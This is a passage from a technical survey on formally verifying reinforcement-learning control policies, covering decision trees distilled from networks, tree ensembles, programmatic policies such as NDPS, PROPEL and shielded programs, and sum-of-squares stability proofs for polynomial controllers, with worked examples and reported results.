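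The cart-pole proof is much more limited. The task was to drive the cart to the right without letting the pole tilt past a set angle. The proof assumes that all four state variables start within 0.05 of zero, and it covers only ten of the episode's 200 steps. It also replaces the equations of motion with a linear approximation, which is good while the pole is nearly upright, but it does not bound the approximation's error. Z3 took 1.5 seconds to complete the proof.

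Neither the network nor the tree extracted from it was stable, even though both had a perfect return, because the reward requires only that the pole stays up. To prove stability, Bastani and colleagues therefore extracted a three-node tree from a different teacher, a classical controller that they computed from the plant equations. Each leaf of this tree holds a linear formula, and they found a Lyapunov function for the leaf that contains the upright position. Under a polynomial approximation of the plant, the region of attraction includes every state whose four variables are all within 0.03 of zero. Their general method, which intersects the leaf's own region of attraction with the leaf's box, has a gap. A trajectory could leave the box on its way to the target and come under a different leaf's control. The argument holds if the whole Lyapunov set fits inside the box.

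### How far a state can move before the action changes

The distance from a state to the nearest leaf with a different action determines a tree's local robustness at that state. If reaching that leaf requires changing the ball's position by 0.5 and its speed by 2, the distance is the larger change, 2, because the definition lets every variable change at once by up to the same amount.

Bastani and colleagues computed this distance at five random states for the 769-node Pong tree, which took under 3 seconds per state. The distances ranged from 0.5 to 2.8. Reluplex, a network verifier from 2017, took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds for a network at four of the same states, and it had not finished the fifth after an hour. Reluplex was computing the distance only to within 0.1, which is easier than the 0.00001 accuracy achieved for the tree.

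The network in this comparison was a separate one that they trained on the extracted variables, not the tree's teacher, which reads screen images. The gap is probably smaller now, since network verifiers have improved. Marzari and colleagues list Marabou, an extension of Reluplex, among the current ones. The size of the tree also affects verification time. DAgger's tree for the same Pong score is about ten times as large, and checking each state took 36 to 40 seconds, about thirteen times as long.

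### Between the time steps

The proofs so far check the state only at the moments when the controller acts. A real machine keeps moving between those moments and may leave the safe region and return before the next check. *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* (Schilling, Lukina and colleagues, 2023) gives an algorithm that also covers the time between actions.

While the controller holds an action fixed, the algorithm describes the plant's motion with a Taylor model, a polynomial plus an interval that bounds its error. Evaluating the model over the whole control period encloses every state the plant can reach during that period. Evaluating it at the end of the period gives the set of states for the tree's next decision. The algorithm passes this set down the tree. If the set reaches leaves with different actions, the algorithm splits it at each threshold it straddles.

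Schilling and colleagues tested the algorithm on trees that imitate networks. The largest tree has 177 nodes and steers a quadrotor, which has six state variables, along a corridor for 30 control periods. The paper gives two times for proving this tree safe, 84 seconds and 6.5 minutes. An earlier proof for the network that the tree imitates required splitting the set of starting states into 16 parts and took 10 to 59 minutes per part.

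A five-node cart-pole tree gave a stronger result. The algorithm continued until the loop produced no new combinations of pole angle and angular speed, which proves that the pole stays within 0.06 radians of upright forever. (One passage gives this limit in degrees, but that appears to be an error, since the starting angles already reach 0.05 radians.) The proof does not need the cart's position or speed, because the tree never tests them and they do not affect the pole's motion in the plant model. It therefore does not establish that the cart stays on its track.

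No algorithm can decide, for every decision-tree policy, whether it stays safe over unlimited time. Schilling and colleagues prove this even for plants where the action alone sets how fast the state changes. If the number of steps is bounded, the problem is decidable but PSPACE-complete, so it is at least as hard as any NP-complete problem.

Trees also have a disadvantage compared with networks, which usually give similar actions in similar states and so help to keep a set of states together. A tree may give opposite actions on either side of a threshold, which splits the set. In the experience of Schilling and colleagues, the difficulty of a proof depends mainly on how often the reachable set straddles a threshold, and the number of nodes is not necessarily a good guide. Their algorithm could not verify a harder cart-pole task in which the pole starts hanging down.

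### High returns and rare failures

König and colleagues tested whether a high return indicates that a policy is safe. They trained 21 trees with VIPER and 32 policies with SYMPOL, a method that trains trees directly on rewards, then picked three from each group with a cart-pole return of at least 490 out of 500. A policy stops scoring points when the pole tilts more than 0.2094 radians or the cart leaves its track, and the safety proof counts exactly these states as unsafe.

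All six trees passed verification for ten steps, the horizon of the 2018 proof. None passed for 200 steps, and one passed for only 27. A failed check may be a false alarm, so König and colleagues also simulated the VIPER trees from 100 million random starting states. Two of the three high-return trees did fail within 200 steps, one from only 12 of the 100 million starts. A test of 1,000 episodes would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of detecting such a rare failure, and a 95% chance would require about 25 million episodes. Across all 21 VIPER trees, the simulations found real failures in 20.

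No concrete failures were reported for the three SYMPOL trees. The verifier also ran out of memory on some of the six trees, so a missing proof isn't always evidence that a tree is unsafe.

### Repairing a tree from its counterexamples

VESPA uses the violations that the verifier finds to train the tree further. Once a box has left the safe set, it is too late to recover, so training from there would be useless. VESPA therefore records the actions that led to each box. It takes the unsafe part of the box and runs the plant model backwards through those actions, ten steps for cart-pole. This gives an earlier region from which the current tree goes on to fail.

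PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, then adjusts the tree. Half of the training episodes start in the regions that lead to failure, and the other half in the usual states so that the tree still handles those states. The verifier checks the new tree, and on cart-pole the method keeps it only if it passes at least as many steps as the old one. This cycle repeats up to 11 times on cart-pole and 5 times on MountainCarContinuous.

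The baseline runs the same loop, including verification, but starts every training episode from the usual states, so any difference between the two comes from the counterexamples.

| Mean result or number of runs | Before repair | With counterexamples | Without counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole: verified steps, out of 200 | 63.8 | at least 92.7 | at least 85.2 |
| Cart-pole: return, out of 500 | 496 | 423 | 477 |
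| Cart-pole: runs that hit the memory limit | – | 40 of 48 | 26 of 48 |
| MountainCarContinuous: starting range proven | 55.7% | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| MountainCarContinuous: runs fully proven | 0 of 60 | 53 of 60 | 46 of 60 |
| MountainCarContinuous: return | 84 | 92 | 92 |

On cart-pole, the counterexamples mostly saved time. With them, the trees reached an average of at least 85.1 verified steps after two rounds of training, while the baseline needed ten rounds to reach that average. No tree passed verification for all 200 steps. Most runs with counterexamples stopped because the verifier ran out of memory, so the true average is probably above 92.7. The sample excludes 13 training seeds for which the verifier ran out of memory on the original tree before finding a violation.

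König and colleagues suggest that return falls because training episodes end by step 200, while the return counts 500 steps. But the baseline has the same cutoff and lost only 19 points, compared with 73 when episodes started from counterexamples, so those starts must account for much of the loss, possibly because episodes that start partway through a run are even shorter. The median return after repair was still 492, so a minority of badly damaged trees caused most of the drop.

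Some of the cart-pole violations were also false alarms. For 18 trees, König and colleagues split the part of the starting set that led to the first violation into 16 smaller boxes. In 16 of 21 cases, all the smaller boxes passed the step where the larger one had failed. The enclosing boxes add a median of at most 0.02% of the width at each step, but a box that extends even slightly into a neighbouring leaf produces an extra piece with a different action. Some of the improvement in verified steps may therefore come from trees being easier to analyze rather than safer.

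On MountainCarContinuous, the verifier had to prove that the car reaches the top of the hill within 200 steps from any point in the standard starting range. It divided that range into 16,384 narrow strips and checked each one separately. In a coarser check of the original trees, 98.6% of the strips without a proof contained a starting point from which the car missed the goal, so false alarms were rare.

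Counterexamples helped less here. Among pairs of runs where both succeeded, runs with counterexamples took an average of 2.2 rounds to reach a full proof, compared with 2.7 for the baseline. This is probably because the car always starts at rest, so its starting states form a single line, which ordinary training already samples well.

### What grows with the tree and the dimension

Each extra test in a tree adds a threshold that a set of states can straddle, and each extra state variable adds a direction in which the set can straddle one. Splitting the starting set also becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. The 16,384 strips for MountainCarContinuous divide a single axis, and dividing all four axes of cart-pole as finely would take about 7 × 10¹⁶ boxes.

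These differences help explain why Schilling and colleagues proved a cart-pole property for unlimited time, while verification of the trees in *VESPA* ran out of memory before reaching 200 steps. Schilling and colleagues' five-node tree tests only two variables, and its safety property ignores the cart's position. König and colleagues used trees of depth 7, which can have up to 128 leaves. Their property also requires the cart to stay on its track, and their verifier had to account for all four variables.

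### Ensembles of trees

An ensemble adds the scores that many trees give each action and takes the action with the highest total. It can represent more complex policies than a single tree, but each region with constant scores is now an intersection of leaves, one from each tree. Twenty trees with 16 leaves each have 16²⁰ possible intersections, although most are empty. *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (2019) found its method practical on low-dimensional data for up to 25 trees of depth up to 20. It checked how outputs depend on inputs, without a plant in the loop.

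*Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Jain, Cascioli and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for verifying the closed loop over any number of steps. The method groups states by which of a list of conditions they meet, such as "the robot is less than one step from the wall". One group leads to another if the policy can move at least one state in the first into the second. If no path leads from a starting group to an unsafe one, the policy never reaches an unsafe state. If a path exists but no real trajectory follows it, the method adds conditions to split the groups more finely and checks again.

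Each link between groups requires searching for a state in which the ensemble picks a particular action. Jain and colleagues use Veritas, a solver for tree ensembles that accepts only boxes as constraints. To handle a condition such as y − x = 3, they add trees that subtract a large penalty from the action's score whenever the condition is false, so the ensemble cannot pick that action in those states. If x and y are whole numbers from 0 to 9, 93 of the 100 combinations violate this condition, and each needs its own small tree. A third variable with the same range would raise the number of combinations to 1,000. The number of added trees therefore grows exponentially with the number of variables in a condition, although most conditions in this method involve only a few.

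The tree ensembles imitated neural networks on planning tasks such as stacking blocks, delivering packages and storing aircraft parts, and on a control task in which a small robot has to avoid walls. On most of the planning tasks, the ensembles chose nearly the same actions as their teachers and performed about as well. They were usually faster to verify than their teachers, often by orders of magnitude. In several cases Veritas helped to prove an ensemble safe, sometimes within seconds, while verification of its teacher timed out after 12 hours. Replacing Veritas with general-purpose solvers made verification at least ten times slower on all but the smallest tasks.

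In the robot task, one network could drive the robot into a wall. The ensembles trained to imitate it were safe because they turned in the last step before the wall instead of moving forward. Jain and colleagues call this a coincidence, since nothing in the training encouraged the ensembles to differ from the network. A safety property proved for these ensembles would therefore have been false for the network.

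## Policies written as short programs

A programmatic policy is a controller written in a small programming language. A decision tree is the simplest case, with only if-statements and fixed actions. Programs in richer languages can also compute actions with formulas, use earlier measurements or contain loops. A person chooses the language and usually narrows it to a template with gaps for the conditions, sensors and constants. An algorithm then searches for a good way to fill the gaps.

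### A program for a racing car

In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) used a template built from PID controllers to drive a car in the racing simulator TORCS. A PID controller steers a measured quantity towards a target by adding three terms. The first is proportional to the current error, the second to the sum of recent errors (the "integral"), and the third to how fast the measurement is changing (the "derivative"). The controller u = −0.7x for the one-line plant is a PID controller with only the first term and a target of 0. The racing template allows if-statements that choose between PID controllers by testing weighted sums of sensor readings.

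The search produced this program for the accelerator, shown here in simplified notation:

```
if -0.001 < TrackPos < 0.001:
    accelerate = 3.97*(0.44 - RPM) + 0.01*sum(0.44 - RPM) + 48.79*(previous RPM - RPM)
else:
    accelerate = 3.97*(0.40 - RPM) + 0.01*sum(0.40 - RPM) + 48.79*(previous RPM - RPM)
```

The program sets a target engine speed of 0.44 if the car is almost exactly on the centre line, and 0.40 otherwise. It presses the accelerator harder the further the engine is below the target, and eases off if engine speed is rising. The sum in the program covers the five latest readings.

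Suppose the car is on the centre line and the engine has been running steadily at 0.40. The three terms are 0.159, 0.002 and 0, so the car accelerates gently. If the next reading is 0.41, the third term becomes −0.488 and the total drops to −0.37. The program therefore reacts much more strongly to a change in engine speed than to the gap between the engine speed and its target. It uses only two of the car's 29 sensors.

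### NDPS: searching near a neural teacher

Searching for a program directly by its return works poorly, because changing one constant or condition can make a car that completed a lap crash. Neurally directed program search (NDPS), a method by Verma and colleagues, therefore trains a neural network first and then searches for a program that imitates it. NDPS measures how far a program is from the network by summing the differences between their actions over a set of recorded sensor histories.

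NDPS begins by recording a lap driven by the network. It generates a pool of programs that imitate the network on this lap, runs them, and starts from the one with the highest reward. In each round, it adds the sensor histories that the current program encounters to the recorded data, labelled with the network's actions, as DAgger does. It then lists program templates similar in structure to the current program, shortest first, and fits their constants by Bayesian optimization, a method for tuning a few numbers when each trial takes a lot of computation. The program whose actions are closest to the network's becomes the current program. The search stops when a round fails to improve the reward.

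To see which parts mattered, Verma and colleagues removed them one at a time, with a limit of twelve hours per search.

| Controller | Lap time, easier track | Lap time, Aalborg (harder) |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0:54 | 1:50 |
| NDPS | 1:02 | 2:39 |
| NDPS without if-statements | 1:02 | 2:45 |
| Search without a teacher | 2:07 | none finished |
| NDPS without the added histories | none finished | none finished |
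| NDPS without the PID template | none finished | none finished |

The teacher, the added histories and the template were all essential on Aalborg, the harder track. The if-statements mattered least, saving 0.04 seconds on the easier track and about 6 seconds on Aalborg. Most of the program's performance therefore comes from PID control, which a person put into the template.

Verma and colleagues also proved two properties of the accelerator program. The first is that if the engine speed changes by less than 0.006 in total over the last six readings, the acceleration command changes by less than 0.49 from one step to the next. A hand calculation gives nearly the same figure, with up to 0.29 from the derivative term, 0.02 from the proportional term, and 0.16 from the jump between the two targets. The second proof shows that the command stays between −54.53 and 53.03 for all normal sensor readings.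 This bound is of little use in TORCS because the simulator clips commands to a much smaller range.

Like robustness proofs for networks, these two proofs use no model of the plant, so they do not rule out a crash. Verma and colleagues judged that verifiers of the time could not handle their network, which had three layers of 600 neurons and some smaller layers.

### PROPEL: alternating between networks and programs

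NDPS has a fixed teacher network, which causes two problems. The network may behave in ways that no program in the language can copy well, and on difficult tracks it may never learn to drive. Verma, Le and colleagues (2019) addressed both problems in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* with PROPEL, a method that builds a new teacher around the current program in every round.

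PROPEL's teacher takes the action π(s) + λf(s) in state s, where π is the current program, f is a neural network and λ is a small constant. The method holds the program fixed and trains f by ordinary reinforcement learning, so gradients only have to pass through the network. It then fits a new program to the combined controller, again with DAgger-style data. This step is called projection because it replaces a controller outside the programming language with a nearby one inside it.

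Suppose the language for the one-line plant allows only u = −kx and the current program has k = 0.3, which shrinks the error by just a tenth per step. The network might learn to add roughly −0.2x, with some curvature. Projection discards the curvature, which the language can't express, and gives k = 0.5. The next network starts from the improved program.

The theoretical bound on the average shortfall after T rounds, compared with the best program in the language, is of the order

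σ√(1/T + ε) + β,

where ε measures the projection error, β the bias in the gradient and σ its noise. More rounds reduce the 1/T term, and the projection errors do not accumulate from round to round. However, the proof assumes that cost is a convex function of the policy and that the set of programs is convex too. Random mixtures of programs meet the second condition, but a single short program with if-statements generally does not come from a convex set.

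In TORCS, with 25 training runs per track, NDPS inherited its teacher's failures. Both crashed in 68% of runs on one of the two hardest tracks and 92% on the other. PROPEL's programs crashed in 16% of runs on each of those tracks. They were also faster than NDPS's programs on the other three tracks, with a median lap on Aalborg of 147 seconds against 163. Part of the improvement in reliability comes from PROPEL's starting point, a hand-written PID controller that was very slow but never crashed. When Verma and colleagues started PROPEL from trained networks instead, it too failed on several tracks.

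### Fitting a program together with its proof

Neither racing method checks safety during the search. In *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019) made a closed-loop safety proof part of the method and intended the program to run alongside the network.

The template for a branch is a linear formula in the state variables, with constants that start at zero. The fitting step shifts the constants slightly in a random direction and in the opposite direction, runs the plant under both versions, and moves the constants towards the version that scores better. The score rewards closeness to the network's actions and heavily penalizes unsafe states.

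A solver then searches for a polynomial E in the state variables that is positive at every unsafe state, is at most zero at every starting state, and never increases from one step to the next. The states where E ≤ 0 form an invariant set with no unsafe states. For the one-line plant under u = −0.7x, where x starts between −1 and 1 and states with |x| > 2 are unsafe, E = x² − 1 meets all three conditions.

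If the solver finds no such polynomial, the program may be unsafe or the proof may need a more complicated polynomial, and the method does not distinguish between these cases. It picks a starting state, halves the size of the region around it, and fits and checks a new program for that smaller region. Once a proof succeeds, the method stores the program with its invariant and looks for a starting state that no stored invariant covers, to use as the centre of the next attempt. The loop ends when the invariants together cover every starting state, which is not guaranteed to happen.

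One of the paper's examples is an oscillator with position x and velocity y, whose velocity changes at the rate −0.6y − x − x³ + u. It starts with x between −2.5 and 2.5 and y between −2 and 2, and it is unsafe if either exceeds 5 in absolute value. The first program, u = 0.39x − 1.41y, has an invariant that misses the starting state (2.249, 2). Fitting another program from there gives u = 0.88x − 2.34y, whose invariant covers the remaining starting states. The final controller uses the first formula inside the first invariant and the second formula elsewhere in the second invariant. This combined controller has a safety proof for all the starting states, which neither formula has on its own.

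The proof covers unlimited time, but only for a simplified plant. Zhu and colleagues replace the differential equation with steps of 0.01 seconds and assume that the state changes at a constant rate during each step. They acknowledge that this approximation can be poor when the plant is strongly nonlinear. Unlike the continuous-time method for trees, their method does not bound the error or check what happens between steps.

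### How often the program overrides the network

Because the proof covers only the program, Zhu and colleagues guard the network while it runs. At each step, they use the plant model to predict the state that the network's action would lead to. If that state is inside the invariant, they let the action through. If not, they use the program's action instead, which is proven to keep the state inside.

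In this arrangement, the program does not need to match the network's performance, because the network still controls the plant most of the time. A linear formula may be too crude to do a task well but good enough to keep the plant safe. On all 15 test plants, the program alone took longer than the guarded network to bring the plant to a steady state, from 3% longer for a motor to 3.5 times as long for a self-driving car.

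For each plant, the table gives results from 1,000 simulated runs of 5,000 steps. The seven simple plants include a satellite, a car suspension, a model of blood glucose and the cooling of a data centre. Every network had two or three hidden layers.

| Plant | State variables | Neurons in hidden layers | Time to find program and proof | Failures of the network alone | Overrides in 5 million steps | Extra running time |
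|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven simple plants | 2–4 | 240, 200 | 41–168 s | 0 | 0 | 2–9% |
| Quadcopter | 2 | 300, 200 | 67 s | 182 | 185 | 6% |
| Pendulum | 2 | 240, 200 | 1,107 s | 60 | 65 | 10% |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 300, 200 | 998 s | 47 | 1,799 | 6% |
| Self-driving car | 4 | 300, 200 | 185 s | 61 | 236 | 5% |
| Lane keeping | 4 | 240, 200 | 183 s | 36 | 64 | 9% |
| Platoon of 4 cars | 8 | 500, 400, 300 | 609 s | 8 | 8 | 3% |
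| Platoon of 8 cars | 16 | 500, 400, 300 | 1,217 s | 40 | 1,080 | 6% |
| Oscillator with filter | 18 | 240, 200 | 618 s | 371 | 93,703 | 21% |

The guard prevented every failure. On the quadcopter and the pendulum, it acted about once for each failure it prevented. On the platoon of eight cars, the network often repeated its unsafe action immediately after being overruled, so the program overrode it many times in a row. The oscillator had by far the most overrides, at 1.9% of steps. Zhu and colleagues found that 74% of these prevented an unsafe action and the rest were unnecessary. They attribute the unnecessary ones to the penalty for unsafe states, which made the program more cautious and less like the network.

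These override counts depend heavily on the set-up. A second experiment in the same paper varied the polynomial's degree. At the degree used for the table, there were far more overrides, with 40,542 for the pendulum and 128,851 for the self-driving car. Zhu and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. If the number of runs was the same, the program overrode the self-driving car's network in 2.6% of steps, compared with 0.005% in the first experiment.

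The polynomial's degree also affects whether the solver finds an invariant. With degree 2, it found none for the pendulum or the self-driving car within two hours. Degree 8 gave a larger invariant and somewhat fewer overrides, but evaluating the longer polynomial raised the self-driving car's extra running time from 7% to 27%. For the platoon of eight cars, the search at degree 8 ran out of time.

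Because the program is separate from the network, engineers can replace it without retraining the network. Zhu and colleagues tested this with larger networks, of 1,200 and 900 neurons, which took at least 1,500 seconds to train. After they lengthened the pole in cart-pole by 15 centimetres, the old network failed in 3 of 1,000 runs. They found a new program and proof in 239 seconds, and the program prevented all three failures by overriding the network 8 times. When they added an obstacle to the self-driving task, the network failed 203 times on its own, and the new program had to override it 108,320 times.

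### Whether programs generalise better than networks

Supporters of programmatic policies often claim that programs handle unfamiliar situations better than networks do. In the 2018 racing experiments, NDPS's programs completed all four unseen tracks, while the networks crashed on every one. The programs also coped better with faulty sensors. When the engine-speed and track-position sensors failed half the time, the program drove 1,976 metres on the easier track before crashing, compared with 21 metres for the network.

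The 2019 results are more mixed. Five tracks give 20 pairings of a training track with a different test track. PROPEL's programs usually finished the test track in 10 pairings and the networks in 2, although the networks were faster in those two. But most of the networks trained on the two hardest tracks could not finish their own training track, so their failures elsewhere are weak evidence about generalisation. Excluding those two training tracks leaves 12 pairings, of which the programs usually finished 5 and the networks 2.

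In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) argue that the form of the policy did not cause the difference in racing. They suspected that the programs handled sharper turns because they drove more slowly. To test this, they trained networks with the same algorithm but halved the reward for speed along the track.

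Of 30 networks trained on the easier track, 13 learned to complete it. Ten of those 13 also finished one unfamiliar track, and nine finished the other. Only 4 of 15 networks trained on Aalborg learned to complete it, but all four also finished both unfamiliar tracks. They were faster than NDPS's program on all three tracks, so a network does not have to be slower than the program to generalise. The experiment is good evidence that the reward caused much of the original gap. Training was also unreliable, since more than half the networks never learned to complete the track they trained on.

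In Karel, a grid world where a robot climbs stairs or collects markers, the inputs explain much of the difference between programs and networks. Earlier researchers trained both on grids of at most 12 by 12 and tested them on grids of 100 by 100. Programs kept a perfect score on two of the five tasks, while networks that saw the whole grid scored almost nothing on any. But the programs sensed only the squares around the robot. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simple network those same local readings plus its own last action, and it scored perfectly on four of the five tasks at the larger size. The programs had scored only 0.21 and 0.45 out of 1 on two of those four. Local inputs help because they allow rules such as "follow the right-hand wall", which work in a maze of any size.

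In a third task, the car has to leave a parking space narrower than those it trained on. Two of 30 programs and none of 15 networks succeeded from all 100 test positions, but both usually failed, with average success rates of 16% for programs and 18% for networks.

Rajabpour and colleagues still expect programs to have an advantage where the task needs a data structure that networks struggle to learn. They tested a maze with few walls, where an agent cannot rely on following a wall. A language model wrote Python programs and arrived at breadth-first search, a standard algorithm that explores all squares in order of distance and works on any map. The neural policy scored about 0.1 out of 1, even on mazes of the size it was trained on. The comparison is only a demonstration, because the program search was run only once and breadth-first search assumes that the agent can jump between distant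 squares.

Together, the racing and Karel results suggest that whether a policy uses few inputs and drives cautiously matters more than whether it is a program. A restrictive language has the practical advantage of encouraging both traits without anyone having to identify them in advance, but engineers can get much of the same benefit by changing a network's inputs and reward.

### Choosing the language

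The designer has to know roughly what a good controller looks like before the search begins. In racing, NDPS could not produce a program that finished a lap without the PID template. In Zhu and colleagues' method, the user chooses the form of the formula and the degree of the invariant.

A broad language makes the search much harder because each gap in the template multiplies the number of possible structures. Suppose each condition and each controller in the racing template uses one of the 29 sensors. A program with one if-statement has one condition and two controllers, so there are 29³ (about 24,000) combinations before the search fits any constants. A program with five nested if-statements, the most that NDPS allowed, has five conditions and six controllers, so there are about 10¹⁶ combinations. Teachers and templates reduce the search but do not guarantee that it finds the best program.

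Researchers know how small the best program can be for at least one class of problems. *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (Shabadi, Fijalkow and Matricon, 2024) studies flat worlds divided into polygonal regions that each allow movement only in certain directions. The agent has to reach a target region in as few moves as possible. Programs consist of loops that repeat a list of rules until the agent reaches a given edge. A rule has the form "from this edge, go to the first of these segments that you can reach, as close as possible to this end".

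Loops keep such programs short even when the best path circles the target many times. In one example with five regions, the agent follows a spiral, and four rules describe the whole route however many turns it takes. Shabadi and colleagues prove that for n regions, there is a program that follows a shortest path and whose size is at most proportional to n⁴. The regions have at most n² edges in total, and the program needs at most one loop for each edge. The m-th loop contains at most 12m instructions, so the total is at most about 6n⁴. For the five regions in the example, the sum is 3,900, so the bound can be very loose. It also counts each coordinate as taking constant space, however many digits it needs.

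The result assumes a known, deterministic, two-dimensional world and a language designed for it. In three dimensions, even the question of whether any path to the target exists is undecidable. Shabadi and colleagues leave open how to learn such programs, how to verify them, and whether much smaller programs would do almost as well.

Some recent methods drop the neural teacher or the fixed language. *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (2026) describes how to search for compact game-playing programs using only a reward and a simulator. *EliteTable* (2026) describes a system that prompts for Python policies and repairs them. Prompting removes the need for a hand-made template, but much of the human knowledge moves into the prompt. For a walking robot, the prompt explains what each sensor reading means, how the motors are ordered and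 how the reward works.

The freedom of a general-purpose language makes verification harder. Zhu and colleagues restrict their programs to linear branches and conditions that are polynomial inequalities, so the solver only has to handle polynomials if the plant model is also polynomial. *DiPRL* similarly restricts its language to linear tests and a fixed action in each branch, which makes its programs equivalent to oblique trees.

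Memory makes a program harder to verify, because anything the program remembers becomes part of the closed loop's state. The racing program sums five engine-speed readings, so a closed-loop proof would also have to track the four earlier ones. A lunar-landing policy in *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (2025) takes the previous state and the last action as inputs, and *EliteTable* lets a policy store whatever it needs during an episode. Loops inside the program also make verification harder, since the verifier may need a separate invariant for each loop and a proof that the loop ends.

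## Polynomial and piecewise-affine controllers

A polynomial controller computes its action as a polynomial in the measurements, such as u = −2x + (2/3)x³. A piecewise-affine controller divides the state space into finitely many regions and applies a linear-plus-constant formula in each. Control engineers favour both forms because they keep the closed loop simple. When a polynomial controller is applied to a polynomial plant, the closed loop is also polynomial, so proving stability reduces to proving inequalities between polynomials. If the plant and controller are both piecewise-affine, the closed loop is too, and a verifier can check it region by region with linear arithmetic.

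### Sums of squares

In continuous time, a Lyapunov function V must have a negative rate of change along trajectories everywhere except at the target. This rate is V̇ = ∇V(x)·f(x, π(x)), where f gives the rate of change of the state. If V, the plant and the controller are all polynomials, V̇ is one too. Proving stability then means proving that certain polynomials are never negative. This is hard in general, but a sum of squares of polynomials cannot be negative, and checking whether a polynomial can be written as such a sum is much easier.

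The polynomial p(x) = x⁴ − x² + 1 can be written as m(x)ᵀQm(x), where m(x) lists the monomials 1, x and x², and Q is a symmetric matrix. Several matrices give the same p, because x² arises both as x·x and as 1·x². The polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when at least one of these matrices has no negative eigenvalues. One such matrix gives p = (x² − 1/2)² + 3/4. Matching the coefficients of p puts linear conditions on Q, and the matrices without negative eigenvalues form a convex set. Finding such a Q is therefore a convex optimisation problem, for which standard solvers exist.

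To limit the proof to a region V ≤ ρ, the solver searches for a sum-of-squares polynomial λ(x) such that −V̇ − λ(x)(ρ − V) is also a sum of squares. Inside the region, λ and ρ − V are both at least zero, so V̇ cannot be positive. Adding a small positive margin to this condition makes the decrease strict.

### Polynomial copies of a saturating teacher

Suppose a state x changes at the rate x + u and the teacher is u = −2 tanh x. The teacher is close to −2x near zero and levels off at ±2 for large |x|, like a neural policy with a limited output. The first two terms of its Taylor series give the cubic student u = −2x + (2/3)x³.

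With V = x², the student's closed loop has V̇ = −2x² + (4/3)x⁴. Choosing ρ = 1.44 and λ = (4/3)x² gives

−V̇ = (4/3)x²(1.44 − x²) + 0.08x².

The last term is a square that is zero only at x = 0, so V falls everywhere else in |x| ≤ 1.2. The same calculation works for any ρ below 1.5, which proves stability for |x| below 1.22. This is the student's whole region of attraction, because x grows outside it.

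The teacher's region is larger, since its closed loop, x − 2 tanh x, moves the state back toward zero when |x| is below about 1.92. At x = 1.5 the teacher outputs −1.81, so x falls at a rate of 0.31, while the student outputs only −0.75, so x rises at a rate of 0.75. The certificate therefore applies only to the student. The table adds three other students an engineer might choose for the same teacher.

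| Controller | Formula | Rate of change at x = 1.5 | Stable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | −2 tanh x | −0.31 | \|x\| < 1.92 |
| Taylor cubic | −2x + (2/3)x³ | +0.75 | \|x\| < 1.22 |
| Cubic fitted by least squares for \|x\| ≤ 2 | −1.73x + 0.21x³ | −0.39 | \|x\| < 1.86 |
| Linear | −2x | −1.50 | every x |
| Ratio of polynomials | −6x/(3 + x²) | −0.21 | \|x\| < 1.73 |

Fitting the cubic over the whole range of interest instead of matching the teacher at zero recovers most of the lost region. The linear student is more dangerous, because someone who verified it but ran the teacher would have a false guarantee. Its proof of stability is correct and covers every starting state, but under the teacher, a state that starts at x = 2 drifts away.

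A non-constant polynomial cannot level off. At x = 3 the teacher outputs −1.99, but the fitted cubic outputs about +0.5 and the Taylor cubic +12, and both push the state the wrong way. A higher degree can improve the fit inside the range, but the polynomial still diverges somewhere outside it. Clipping the action would prevent very large outputs but not the wrong sign, and the clipped loop would no longer be polynomial.

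A ratio of two polynomials can stay bounded, and *On the Design of Rational Polynomial State Feedback Controllers* (2025) studies such controllers. The ratio in the table matches the same two Taylor terms as the first cubic, but its magnitude never exceeds 1.74. Sum-of-squares proofs still apply because the denominator, 3 + x², is always positive. Multiplying −V̇ by this denominator gives −(3 + x²)V̇ = 2x²(3 − x²), which is positive for 0 < |x| < 1.73.

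### The cart-pole stability proof of 2018

Bastani and colleagues used sums of squares for their cart-pole stability proof, after finding that the neural teacher and the tree distilled from it were both unstable. Besides the reward, the available actions were probably an obstacle to stability, because a controller that can only push left or right at full force cannot hold the cart still at its target.

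They then allowed forces of any size up to a limit and replaced the neural teacher with a classical controller, an iterative linear quadratic regulator. This method approximates the plant by linear equations along a planned trajectory, finds the best actions for a quadratic cost, and repeats the calculation along the improved trajectory. They planned 50 steps ahead with three repetitions. Because planning was slow, they used a single precomputed linear formula instead when every state variable was within 0.05 of zero. VIPER extracted a three-node tree with linear formulas in its leaves from this controller, and the tree also had a return of 200.

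For the proof, Bastani and colleagues replaced the cart-pole equations, which contain sines and cosines, with a degree-5 Taylor approximation. They chose a quadratic V that works for the linearised loop, then had the solver find the largest ρ for which V still decreases under the degree-5 model. This took 3.9 seconds and gave a region that contains the box of states within 0.03 of zero. A method that checks the state space piece by piece ran for more than ten minutes and covered only 10⁻¹⁵ of the volume. At the time, they knew of no other method for proving a neural policy stable.

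The stability proof covers only a box of states smaller than the box of starting states in the paper's ten-step safety proof, where each variable could be up to 0.05 from zero. Throughout this smaller box, the teacher was already a linear formula, which engineers could have verified in the same way without a tree. The stability proof also doesn't bound the error of the Taylor approximation.

They also extracted a tree for a harder task with continuous actions, controlling the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The tree had 9,757 nodes and a return of 4,014, compared with the teacher's 4,189. They did not prove any properties of this tree.

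### How the cost grows

For a polynomial of degree 2d in n variables, m(x) contains every monomial up to degree d, so Q has (n + d)!/(n!d!) rows. Zhu and colleagues used a sum-of-squares solver to find the polynomial invariants for their programs. The table shows their verification times and the number of rows needed for an invariant of each degree. The condition that the invariant never increases can require an even larger matrix, depending on the plant.

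| Plant | State variables | Degree of invariant | Rows in Q | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 4 | 6 | 22.6 s |
| Pendulum | 2 | 8 | 15 | 23.6 s |
| Self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 15 | 24 s |
| Self-driving car | 4 | 8 | 70 | 25.1 s |
| Platoon of 8 cars | 16 | 2 | 17 | 173 s |
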